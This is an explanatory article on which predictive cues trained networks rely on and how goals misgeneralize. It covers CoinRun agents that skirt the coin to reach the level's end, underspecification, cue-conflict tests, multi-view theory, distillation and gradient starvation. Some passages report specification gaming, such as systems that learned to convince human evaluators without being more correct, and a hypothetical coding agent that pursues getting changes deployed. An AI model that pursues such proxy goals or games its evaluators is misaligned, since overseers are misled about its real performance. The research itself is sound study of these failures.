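# Which Predictive Cues Trained Models Rely On, and How Goals Misgeneralize

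## What it means for a model to rely on one cue rather than another

Machine-learning models learn a task from examples, which usually allow more than one way of getting the answers right. A program that recognizes ducks in photographs can use the bird or the water around it, since most pictures of ducks contain both. Any property of the input that helps predict the right answer is a cue. The intended cue is the one the designers want the model to use, and a proxy cue is one that merely accompanies it in the training examples. Which of them a trained model uses makes little practical difference while they appear together, but can determine whether the model is useful or harmful when they don't.

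The video game CoinRun is a simple example of the problem. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents (programs that choose actions) on a version in which the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. The agents got 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the round, and no points for anything else. The designers wanted the agents to go to the coin, but on these levels going right earned the same reward.

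The position of the coin and the position of the right end are redundant cues because either one is enough to collect the reward on every training level. Cues can also be nearly redundant. If one training level in a thousand had its coin somewhere else, an agent that always went right would still succeed on the other 999. A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data. This differs from its availability, which is how easily a given model can extract and use it. The coin and the right end are equally predictive here, but a small object among moving enemies may be much harder for a network to pick out than a fixed direction of travel.

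### How training adjusts a model

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and a loss function, which measures the model's errors on the training examples as a single number, lower for a better fit. The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Each step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is the step size. Agents learn in much the same way, but from reward instead of correct labels. The agent plays many rounds, and each update makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. On the coin levels, progress toward the coin was always progress toward the right end too, so the update strengthens the same actions whether the goal is described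 as reaching the coin or reaching the right end.

Chance also affects a training run through the starting weights, the order of the examples and, for an agent, the levels it encounters. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different weights.

Suppose two cues, x₁ and x₂, are both +1 for one class and both −1 for the other, and a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which should equal +1 or −1 accordingly. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, the squared error depends only on the sum of the weights, and any pair that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. If the weights start at 0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. When the cues then conflict, with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, the output is −0.2, which matches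 the sign of the second cue. If the starting weights were swapped, the output would match the sign of the first cue, again with zero training error.

If the second cue is instead three times as strong (±3) but no more predictive, each gradient update changes its weight three times as much as the first cue's, and that weight multiplies a signal three times as large. When both weights start at zero, the second cue ends up supplying nine tenths of the output, solely because it is more available. Real networks are not linear, and showing what gradient descent does in them takes much more work, but this example already shows that both the starting weights and the availability of a cue influence which cue a model relies on.

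### Why accuracy cannot show which cue is in use

Training accuracy cannot show which rule a model has learned, because both rules give the same answers on the training levels. Testing on examples held back from training, the usual safeguard, does not help either, because those examples come from the same source and carry the same coincidence. A held-back coin level also has its coin at the right end. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* gives an example with pictures of stars and moons, in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. A network that has learned only these positions will sort new pictures with the same arrangement without a mistake.

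D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when the models behave differently elsewhere, because the pipeline has no means of choosing the right one. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the proxy carries information that the intended cue lacks. Their example of such a conflict is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. If the doctors knew things that the photograph does not show, the most accurate model on that data has to use the ink, and one would expect every run to show the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that used the intended cue would score as well as any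 other, and runs that differ only in their seed may rely on different cues. But if one cue is far more available than the other, every run may rely on it, so agreement between runs does not rule out underspecification.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses a narrower definition and calls a setting underspecified when several features would each allow perfect accuracy on the training set. It concludes that whichever cue the model adopts, someone could choose a later task for which that cue is wrong. Nothing in the coin levels makes the coin the true goal. The reward program refers to the coin, but the rewards it gave during training fit "go right" just as well. To tell the two goals apart, the model needs information from outside those levels, such as a few levels in which the coin is elsewhere.

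### Where the cues come apart

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model saw in training and those it meets later. Many shifts leave the true goal and the proxy goal as hard to tell apart as before. For example, new background scenery changes how the levels look, but the coin is still at the right end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a shift proxy-distinguishing when levels that distinguish the two goals make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The danger of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one, because the model then has little chance to learn the difference in training but meets it in nearly every level of deployment.

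One can sort the places in a level of the coin game into a table by whether each has the coin and whether it is the right-hand end.

| | The place is the right end | The place is not the right end |
|---|---|---|
| **The coin is there** | Occurs in training. Both rules lead here. | Never occurs in training. Only "go to the coin" leads here. |
| **No coin is there** | Never occurs in training. Only "go right" leads here. | Occurs in training. Neither rule leads here. |

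In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent never sees a coin anywhere else or an end without a coin. A level with the coin moved to the middle contains both, and the agent has to head for either the coin or the end. A test like this, on inputs for which the cues point to different answers, is called a cue-conflict test.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built the same kind of table for images. They number the colors and shapes from 1 to L, train only on the diagonal, where the color and shape numbers match, and use the shared number as the label. Both cues fit this training data equally well. The loss is an average of non-negative terms, so it reaches zero only if the model is right on every diagonal cell. A model that labels every image in the grid by color therefore reaches zero loss, and so does one that labels every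 image by shape. No model can do both, because color and shape give different labels for any image off the diagonal.

To find out which cue a trained model relies on, Scimeca and colleagues test it on the whole grid and score its predictions once against each cue's labels. A model that follows color alone scores 100% as a color classifier and 1/L as a shape classifier, where L is the number of values per cue. With three values per cue, the shape score is 33%, because only one of the three colors paired with each shape has the same label as the shape.

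Reliance on a cue is a matter of degree, since many models fit the diagonal, where the two cues agree, without consistently following either. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) separate how easily a learner uses each feature from whether it generalizes by rule or by overall resemblance. A single conflict test confounds the two. Suppose a learner has seen a green diamond labeled "dax" and a purple circle labeled "fep", and now has to name a green circle. Its answer shows which feature it uses more easily. If it has also seen a purple diamond labeled "fep", shape no longer predicts the name, so a learner that looks for the simplest sufficient rule will go by color and answer "dax". The extra example doesn't help a learner that judges by overall resemblance, because the purple diamond shares neither color nor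 shape with the green circle. So a model may have used the proxy because it found that cue easier or because it uses every cue that has accompanied the answer, and the remedies for these could well differ.

Conflict tests also have weaknesses. The best-known test images come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues object that this process lets traces of shape leak into the texture, and that one cue often drowns out the other. If a keyboard covered in elephant texture is no longer recognizable as a keyboard, the answer "elephant" is weak evidence that the model prefers texture. They also criticize the usual score, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue. A model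 that identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%, though the first can hardly use either cue.

The coin game has a related limitation, because a test can separate only the cues that the experimenter thought to vary. Moving the coin distinguishes "go to the coin" from "go right", but it doesn't distinguish "go right" from "go to the tall wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues raise this alternative themselves, and testing it requires a further experiment.

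### Three outcomes when the coin moves

If the coin is halfway along the level, the agent may take it, as intended. Its skills may instead fail in the unfamiliar scene, so that it runs into the first enemy or gets stuck against a ledge. Or it may clear every obstacle, pass the coin and finish at the right end, as Langosco and colleagues' agents generally did. Only this last outcome is goal misgeneralization, which is competent pursuit of an unintended goal under distribution shift, despite correct feedback in training. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, had already argued for treating robustness of capabilities and robustness of goals as separate dimensions.

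*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both a loss of competence and the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in a single environment. The agent has to visit colored spheres in a hidden order, and in training it has a partner that knows the order, so following the partner works. If the experimenters turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck. If they swap in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skillfully and collects repeated penalties, although it can observe them. It would have done better standing still. The main reason to treat the two failures separately is that an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal uses its skills to pursue that goal.

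Shah and colleagues count a model as having a goal in some setting if its behavior there can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. They do not require the model to represent the goal internally or desire it. Goals are also easier to separate from competence in agents than in classifiers. If an agent dodges enemies on its way to the wrong place, we can see its skill in the dodging and its error in the destination. When a classifier labels a duck as a boat, we see only the wrong answer, so it is harder to tell whether it lacked the ability to classify the image correctly or relied on the wrong cue.

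### A wrong goal from a correct reward

If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the right end of the level, because they assumed the coin would always be there, the agent would behave the same way on the new levels, but the fault would lie in the reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, distinguishes the two cases by their specification, meaning the reward function or training data that define what the system should do. An incorrect specification leads to specification gaming, in which the system does something the designers rewarded but did not want. Goal misgeneralization becomes possible when several goals fit the specification equally well in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates specification gaming with systems that learned from feedback on their answers and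 became better at convincing human evaluators without being correct more often.

In the coin game, scoring the unwanted behavior with the original reward function shows whether the reward or the learned goal was at fault. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the reward was right and the learned goal was wrong. A high score would mean the reward was at fault. The check is less decisive when the feedback came from people and no one can say for certain how they would have judged the new situation.

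Both faults can also occur together (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). DeepMind's plan describes a hypothetical coding system that earns reward for each change to a program that its reviewers accept and deploy. Reviewers sometimes accept code with subtle defects, so the reward is partly wrong. Even when they judge correctly, the goals "write good code" and "get changes deployed" are both consistent with the rewards the system receives.

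Researchers agree more on the distinction than on what to call it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists underspecification as a frequent cause of misspecified goals, while DeepMind's plan ties it to misgeneralization. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses "misspecification" to mean that a model has picked the wrong cue.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Proofs give the most certain explanations of why a model comes to rely on one cue rather than another. Under stated assumptions about the data and the network, a theorem can establish which cues gradient descent will learn and in what order. The result is guaranteed only under those assumptions, which usually describe networks far simpler than those in use.

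Experiments with planted cues lack that generality, but they test real networks. Because researchers put the cues into the data themselves, they know which cues the model could use and can change predictivity while holding availability fixed, or the reverse. These experiments don't show whether a colored patch or an inserted word behaves like the cues that occur naturally in large datasets.

A case report such as the one on CoinRun shows that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often. The goal it attributes to the agent is also an interpretation of behavior that other goals might explain. Controlled studies investigate frequency and cause by training many agents and varying one thing at a time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train each agent to reach one colored shape at a time in a maze, and train some of them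 on a second shape afterwards. They then offer the agents pairs of objects, 276 in all. The training objective doesn't determine the choice between two unfamiliar objects, so the agents' choices show how their training histories shape what they pursue, though only in a very small environment.

Detection tests have a more practical aim, since designers outside the laboratory don't have a list of the cues. They can train several models that differ only in their random seeds and look for inputs on which the models disagree. Disagreement is good evidence that the training data did not fully determine what the models learned. Agreement is much harder to interpret. For example, ten agents that all run to the right end of a level agree with one another, and on levels where the coin is also there, they behave the same way as an agent that pursues the coin.

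## Proofs for equally good cues: the multi-view theory

When both cues were equally strong in the two-weight example, the linear model used both, in proportions that depended on its starting weights. A nonlinear network can favor one cue much more heavily. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved that under certain conditions a small network learns only one of two equally good cues for almost every class, with the choice depending on its random starting weights.

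Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to know why an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, makes fewer mistakes than its members do, even when the members differ only in their random seeds. Each member already fits the training data perfectly, and all of them score about the same on new data, so it is hard to see what averaging could add. Their explanation is that the members have learned different cues.

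### Four cues and two classes

Allen-Zhu and Li begin with a small example in which a network has to tell two classes apart. Class 1 has the cues v₁ and v₂, and class 2 has v₃ and v₄. In 80% of the examples, both cues of the correct class appear at full strength. In another 10% only the first appears, and in the last 10% only the second. Every example also contains one cue of the wrong class at a tenth of full strength.

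The 80% with both cues are multi-view data, and the other 20% are single-view data. A car, for instance, is recognizable from its wheels, headlights or windows. Most photographs show all of them, but a picture from the front may not show the wheels. A headlight may also look a little like a cat's eye, which would make it a faint cue for the wrong class.

Early in training, the network learns one cue per class, say v₁ and v₃. These two cues are enough to classify all the multi-view examples and half of the single-view ones, which together make up 90% of the data. Once the network classifies an example with a large margin, meaning that its output strongly favors the correct label, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient. So although the multi-view examples also contain v₂ and v₄, their gradients become too small for the network to learn those cues from them. This is an instance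 of gradient starvation.

The remaining 10% of the examples still produce a gradient, but they are too few to teach the network the missing cues. The network fits them by memorizing the random noise in each one, and training accuracy reaches 100%. That noise does not recur in new examples, so the network fails on the 10% that lack the cue it knows, and test accuracy is 90%. The network misses v₂ even though nine out of ten training examples of its class contain it, because eight of those nine also contain v₁, the cue it learned.

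### The formal model

The theorems assume a large number of classes, k. Each input consists of k² patches, like the small squares of an image, and each patch is a vector. Every class has two cues, and all the cues are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. To generate an example, one draws a class at random, puts each of its two cues into a few patches, and adds some cues of other classes at lower strength. Every patch also gets random noise and small traces of other cues.

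In a multi-view example, each cue of the correct class has a total strength of at least 1, and any cue of another class has at most 0.4. In a single-view example, one correct cue, chosen at random, has a strength of at least 1, and the other is much fainter. μ is the share of single-view examples, which are the only ones that a model can misclassify if it has learned only one cue per class. In the four-cue example, μ was 20%.

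The network has m filters for each class. Each filter is a vector of weights, and its inner product with a patch measures how well the two match. To score a class, the network applies a function to the match between each of the class's filters and each patch, then adds up the results. The function is zero for negative matches, grows as the fourth power of small positive ones and is linear for large ones, so the network hardly responds to weak traces. A linear classifier can't suppress these traces. Each has a strength of at most 1/k^1.5, but over k² patches they can add up to √k, which is far more than the signal.

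Allen-Zhu and Li prove that each of the following bounds holds with high probability over the random draws. All four kinds of model classify every training example correctly.

| Model | Error on new examples | Cues learned |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on the labels | Between 0.49μ and 0.51μ | One of the two for almost every class |
| Ensemble of independently trained networks | At most 0.01μ | Both |
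| One network trained to match the ensemble | At most 0.01μ | Both |
| One network trained to match another single network | At most 0.26μ | About three quarters of all cues |

These figures come from the paper's summary. The formal theorems give an even lower bound, 0.001μ, for the ensemble and the network that matches it. A single network's error is close to half of μ because half of the single-view examples contain the cue it missed. An ensemble does better because its members miss different cues, and the number of members it needs grows very slowly with k.

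The bounds on a single network's accuracy are narrow, so two runs can learn different cues for half of the classes and still have almost the same accuracy. This is underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues use the term, but here it follows from a proof about gradient descent.

The theorems do not strictly cover the example with four cues, because they require single-view examples to be rare. In Allen-Zhu and Li's illustrative setting, each of the k classes has about k^0.2 single-view examples, which is two or three when k is 100. The cue that is supposed to be faint in these examples is also faint only when k is enormous. One set of values that the proof allows gives it a strength of about 1/k^0.2, which is still 0.4 when k is 100. The results are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in any particular dataset.

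### What decides which cue wins

The proof also contains an explicit condition for which of a class's two cues the network will learn. Let Λ₁ be the best match between cue 1 and any of the class's filters before training starts, and let Λ₂ be the same for cue 2. Let S₁ and S₂ measure how strongly each cue appears in the multi-view training examples. To compute S, one raises the cue's strength in each patch to the power q, adds these up and averages over the examples. The exponent q is the one in the network's response to small matches, which is 4 in the main setting. Cue 1 wins if

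Λ₁ ≥ Λ₂ · (S₂/S₁)^(1/(q−2)) · (1 + 1/log²m).

The last factor is a small safety margin that excludes near ties. The rest follows from how quickly a match grows. While Λ is small, each step of gradient descent increases it by an amount proportional to S·Λ^(q−1). This can be approximated by the continuous equation dΛ/dt = c·S·Λ^(q−1), where c is a constant. Its solution stays small for a long time and then grows rapidly. The time before the rapid growth is proportional to 1/(S·Λ^(q−2)), with Λ at its starting value, so the match for the cue with the larger starting value of S·Λ^(q−2) grows rapidly first.

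Suppose the two cues are equally strong and start with matches of 0.011 and 0.010. With q = 4, the second match has reached only about 0.024 when the first reaches 0.5. By then the network is close to classifying most examples of the class using the first cue, and once the gradient from those examples fades, the second match stops growing. The initial difference between the weights stayed the same in the linear example, but here a 10% lead grows to a ratio of roughly twenty to one.

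When two cues are equally strong, the starting weights favor each one half of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the weaker cue can still win when one is consistently stronger, and they prove that its chance is at least one over some power of m, though that can be very small. With q = 4, the weaker cue needs a starting advantage equal to the square of the ratio between the strengths. If the stronger cue is 10% stronger in every patch, the weaker cue must start with a filter that matches it 21% better than any filter matches the stronger cue. With a hundred filters per class, this happens in about one run in five. If the stronger cue is three times as strong, the weaker cue needs a match nine times as good. The best of a hundred random filters typically matches a cue by about 2.5 standard deviations, so the weaker cue would need a filter more than 22 standard deviations out, which practically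 never happens.

Even a modest difference in availability therefore shifts the odds considerably, although both cues are equally predictive.

### How soft labels teach the missing cue

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another model or an ensemble, the teacher. Instead of the label "cat", the student might get a soft label such as "90% cat and 10% car". It is puzzling that soft labels help when the student already classifies every training example correctly and the teacher learned from the same data.

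In the example with four cues, suppose a picture of class 1 contains v₁ and v₂ at full strength and v₄ at a tenth. An ensemble that has learned all four cues gives the two classes scores in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A single network that learned only v₃ for class 2 doesn't respond to v₄, so its score for class 2 is zero. Training on the ordinary label doesn't correct this, because the network already classifies the picture correctly. If the network is trained to match the ensemble's scores instead, it has to respond to v₄ to produce the 0.1, so it learns a cue for class 2 from pictures of class 1.

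In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. Allen-Zhu and Li analyze a student that first trains on the labels and then matches a second, independently trained network. Before the matching, each network has learned about half of all the cues. The theorem assumes the cues are equally strong, so about half of the teacher's cues are new to the student, and the student ends up with about three quarters of all the cues. It misses the remaining quarter, so its error is close to 0.25μ.

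### Evidence from image classifiers

Allen-Zhu and Li tested these ideas on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small color photographs with ten and a hundred classes. They trained ten ResNets, a common type of image network, from different seeds and compared a single network with the average of all ten. They also trained the sum of the ten as one large network. The table gives CIFAR-100 test accuracies in percent, with a kernel model in the last row.

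| Model | Single | Ensemble | Sum trained as one | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 68.88 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 79.03 | 78.12 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 81.83 | 83.81 | 83.56 |
| Kernel model (ResNet10-4) | 31.90 | 38.32 | 41.47 | 31.38 | 27.64 |

The figures for single ResNets are averages over ten runs, while the figure for the kernel model is the best of ten. The sum for ResNet-28-10 uses only four networks because of memory limits.

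Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained copies of ResNet-34 raises accuracy by about five percentage points, but training the ten copies jointly gives a worse result than a single network. The benefit therefore does not come from having ten times as many weights. Jointly trained copies share one loss, so according to the theory, once any copy has learned a sufficient cue, the gradient fades for all of them, whereas copies trained separately each have to find their own cue.

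Kernel models behave differently. They treat a network as a linear function of its weights near the starting point W₀, so that f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨W − W₀, ∇f(W₀, x)⟩. The gradient at the starting point, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) feature map, supplies a fixed set of features, and training only chooses how to combine them. An ensemble of such models benefits from having more features to draw on, but training the models jointly makes better use of the same features. Distillation can't transfer the ensemble's gains to a single model because that model lacks the necessary features. The results fit this account, since the jointly trained sum of the models beats the ensemble and distillation doesn't help. Much of the earlier theory of neural networks relied on this linear approximation and would have missed the competition between cues.

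Distillation works for the ResNets, though less completely than in the theorem. The ResNet-34 student recovers about 40% of the gain from the ensemble, and the ResNet-28-10 student about 72%. Allen-Zhu and Li also distilled ten ResNet-34 students from the ensemble with different seeds and averaged the students. Accuracy rose from 73.57% to 75.60%, a gain of about two points, compared with about five from averaging the original networks. This suggests that the students share more cues than the original networks did but did not learn all of them, since averaging should then have added almost nothing.

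Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments are evidence against an older explanation, that an ensemble merely averages out the luck that makes some training runs turn out better than others. Single networks hardly vary in accuracy on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points for the ResNets they tested. They also generated artificial data from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, without any multi-view structure. Runs on those data often varied more, by 0.5 to 1 point, yet ensembles brought almost no benefit. In one typical setting, the best single network scored 92.1% and the best ensemble 91.7%.

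For more direct evidence that photographs contain redundant cues, they froze the early layers of a trained ResNet-28-4 and trained new final layers on the 128 channels from those layers. Networks that received only an eighth of the channels reached 74.93% accuracy, compared with 78.53% with all of them. The accuracy of an ensemble of eight barely changed, from 81.84% to 81.74%, but its members received different channels and so together still had access to all 128. When they instead averaged the channels in groups of eight, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 79.14%.

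Heat maps of ten ResNet-34s also show that networks trained from different seeds respond to different parts of the same car. Together, these results show that a small part of the available information is often sufficient and that networks with nearly identical accuracy extract different information from the same data. They don't prove that each network learns one natural cue per class and ignores the rest, since no one has a list of the cues in CIFAR photographs.

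### A challenge from repeated self-distillation

If a self-distilled student combines its own cues with its teacher's, a third network that learns from that student should learn still more cues. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested this by repeating the procedure three times on CIFAR-10 with two architectures, with and without data augmentation, and with three weights for the true labels. Accuracy rose in every round in only two of these twelve settings. For example, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 without augmentation went from 95.57% to 95.80% and then to 95.58% and 95.62%. With augmentation and the same weight on the labels, accuracy rose steadily from 97.15% to 97.44%.

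The result counts against the multi-view explanation, but less than it may seem to. If each round halved the share of missing cues, a first gain of 0.23 points would be followed by a gain of about 0.1, which is similar to the variation between runs in an experiment with three runs per setting. Allen-Zhu and Li had already reported that further rounds help very little. Still, one would not expect the second round's drop of 0.22 points under their account.

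Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, but flatness does not explain the results well either. On CIFAR-10, the students' solutions were flatter than their teachers'. However, SAM, a training method that explicitly looks for flat minima, produced a more accurate ResNet-18 (96.25%) with a less flat solution than the student's. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%), but its solution was slightly sharper.

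This dispute is about why students improve on their teachers in practice, so it matters only indirectly for the question of which cue a network relies on. The theorem that a single network learns one cue per class is about artificial data and remains valid, but the dispute makes the success of self-distillation weaker evidence that photographs resemble those data.

### Training that brings in the other cue

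The same kind of model can show how changing the training data affects which cues a network learns. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, study a version closer to the coin levels, because every training example contains both cues of its class, with no single-view examples. They count a cue as learned if the network still gives the right answer after they replace the other cue with zeros. With ordinary training, the network learns exactly one cue for almost all classes, yet its accuracy on data of the same kind is perfect.

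Mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels. In Midpoint Mixup the blend is always half and half, so the network is trained to give each of the two classes a probability of one half. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this teaches the network both cues for every class. This happens because the strengths of a class's two cues add up to a constant in their data, so one cue is weak when the other is strong.

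Suppose an example of class A has its first cue at strength 0.9 and its second at 0.1, while an example of class B has the reverse. On an equal blend of the two examples, a network that uses only the first cue of each class scores A much higher than B, although the target is an even split. If the network gives both cues the same weight, the two scores are equal for any such pair. The argument requires cue strengths to vary, because if both cues always appeared at the same fixed strength, a network that used only one of them could also split the blends evenly.

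To test the method on photographs, Chidambaram and colleagues attached a second image from a different class to every training image. All images with the same label were paired with the same second class. When one image in a pair was made stronger, the other was made weaker, and the second image was blanked out at test time. On CIFAR-10, the error was 27.77% with ordinary training, 22.29% with Midpoint Mixup and 18.52% with the usual form of Mixup, which varies the proportions of the blend. On CIFAR-100, Midpoint Mixup reduced the error from 69.28% to 53.61%. The error remains high despite this large improvement, so the theorem's guarantee carries over to photographs only in part.

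Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, can also change the balance between cues. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) study a model in which each example contains one of several good cues, some of them rare. The network learns the common cues and memorizes the noise in the examples with rare ones. For instance, if most cows in the training pictures face right, it may learn to recognize those and memorize the few that face left. Adding mirror images makes both directions equally common, and Shen and colleagues prove that when augmentation balances the cues in this way, the network learns all of them.

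Augmentation can also make an unwanted cue less available. Blurring a picture removes the fine texture of grass but leaves the shape of the cow. In an experiment with a planted spurious cue, Shen and colleagues improved test performance considerably by randomly shifting the cue by up to two pixels in each pass through the data, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. This required knowing what the unwanted cue was.

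FixMatch does not require such knowledge. It learns from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. When the network predicts the class of an unlabeled image with high confidence, FixMatch uses that prediction as the label and trains the network on a distorted copy, often with part of the image blanked out. If the blank covers the cue the network used, the network has to connect the label with whatever is left. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves for a three-layer network that this procedure learns all the cues of each class, whereas training on the labeled images alone fails on up to half of single-view examples. The paper also introduces a variant that covers the regions the network currently relies on, which was more accurate than FixMatch on several image benchmarks.

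### If one of the two cues is a proxy

Allen-Zhu and Li treat both cues as legitimate, since a wheel and a headlight are equally good reasons to call something a car. They do not discuss proxies or goals, but their proof still holds if one cue of each class is labeled as intended and the other as a proxy. It then implies that when the two cues are equally strong, the random seed determines whether the network learns the intended one. Chidambaram and colleagues come close to this point when they note that ordinary training may miss the true signal if the training data contain extra spurious features that are absent from the test data.

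Because the starting weights for each class are independent, the outcome would differ between classes within a single run. A network with a hundred classes would usually rely on the proxy for 40 to 60 of them, and another seed would give a similar number but a different set of classes. Overall accuracy without the proxies could therefore be about equally poor in every run, although the runs would fail on different classes.

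A cue-conflict test is harder for the network than a test with one cue missing. Suppose an image contains the intended cue for class 1 and the proxy cue for class 2. A network that has learned the intended cue for both classes predicts class 1, and one that has learned the proxy for both predicts class 2. If it has learned the intended cue for class 1 and the proxy for class 2, it responds to both, and their relative strength determines the prediction. If it has learned the proxy for class 1 and the intended cue for class 2, it responds to neither. These four combinations are equally likely when the cues are symmetric, so only half of the runs would follow one kind of cue consistently.

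For the same reason, methods that teach a network both cues do not determine which one it should follow. They protect the network when the proxy disappears, because it can still use the intended cue. But when the proxy points to a wrong answer, the network has evidence for both answers. FixMatch has a further weakness because the network labels images itself. If it has learned a proxy first, it will train on the proxy's answers wherever the cues conflict in the unlabeled images.

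The theory also gives a reason to doubt that a few corrective examples will be enough. The single-view examples could have taught the network the missing cue, but it memorized them instead. A designer who adds a handful of examples without the proxy might likewise see perfect training accuracy and no change in which cues the network relies on. The number of examples needed in practice depends on the data and the network, and these theorems don't provide a usable estimate.

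The theorems are about classifiers that learn from labels, so applying them to agents that learn from reward requires a further step. An agent has to choose between going to the coin and going to the right end, so the goal might differ from run to run instead of each run containing a mixture. But if the right end is much more available to the network than the coin, the starting weights will rarely outweigh that advantage, and nearly every seed will produce an agent that goes right.

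## Proofs for unequal cues: why the easier one suppresses the other

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that when a class has two equally strong cues, the random starting weights determine which one a network learns. Most real pairs of cues are unequal, and several proofs now cover that case. Some build on gradient starvation, the effect that kept the network in the multi-view theory from learning the second cue of a class.

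### How a learned cue uses up the gradient

Most classifiers train on the logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, the margin of an example is γ = y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's output, and the loss is log(1 + e^−γ). The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −1/(1 + e^γ). By the chain rule, a step of gradient descent on this example changes each weight by

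Δw = η · 1/(1 + e^γ) · ∂γ/∂w.

The last factor measures how much a change in the weight would raise the margin. The middle factor is the strength of the example's pull, which depends only on the example's current margin, whichever cue produced it. The pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.047 at a margin of 3 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. If a network reaches a margin of 5 on a picture of a cow because of the grass, the picture contributes almost nothing to learning the cow's shape.

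The linear model with two cues shows how large the effect can be. Suppose both cues are always right, the first is three times as strong as the second, and both weights start at zero. One unit of training time is 1/η steps, which is 100 steps at a step size of η = 0.01. After 15 units, the margin is about 5, and the weaker cue contributes only 0.5 of it. A model trained on the weaker cue alone would reach a margin of 2.6 in the same time. On an input that contains only the weaker cue, the model trained on both cues gives the correct class a probability of 62%, compared with 93% for the model trained on the weaker cue alone.

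The pull never reaches zero, so the weaker cue keeps gaining. But its own contribution could reach 2.6 only once the total margin reached 26, which would take more than a billion times as long.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term gradient starvation and proved a version in which the cues differ in frequency. Every example of a class contains the first cue, but only a share r contains the second. Neither cue occurs in the other class, so both are completely reliable where they appear. Let α and β be the network's responses to the two cues, and let z be the output weight that multiplies them. Then

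α′ = r·z/(1 + e^(z(α+β))) + (1 − r)·z/(1 + e^(zα)),

β′ = r·z/(1 + e^(z(α+β))).

Because α is in the denominator of β′, the response to the rarer cue grows more slowly as the response to the common one gets stronger. If training stops once the network reaches a confidence of 1 − δ on the whole class, its confidence on an example with only the rarer cue is at most 1/(1 + e^(−r·log((1−δ)/δ))). For a cue in a tenth of the examples and a required confidence of 99.99%, the limit is 72%. This is better than the 50% from guessing, but a common cue for the other class would easily outweigh the rarer cue. The proof assumes that a straight boundary can separate the classes and that no neuron initially responds to both of them.

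Tachet des Combes and colleagues altered pictures of cats and dogs, making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. A standard network classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The researchers attribute this to brightness being the most frequent cue. But brightness is also very easy to extract, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### A formal definition of starvation

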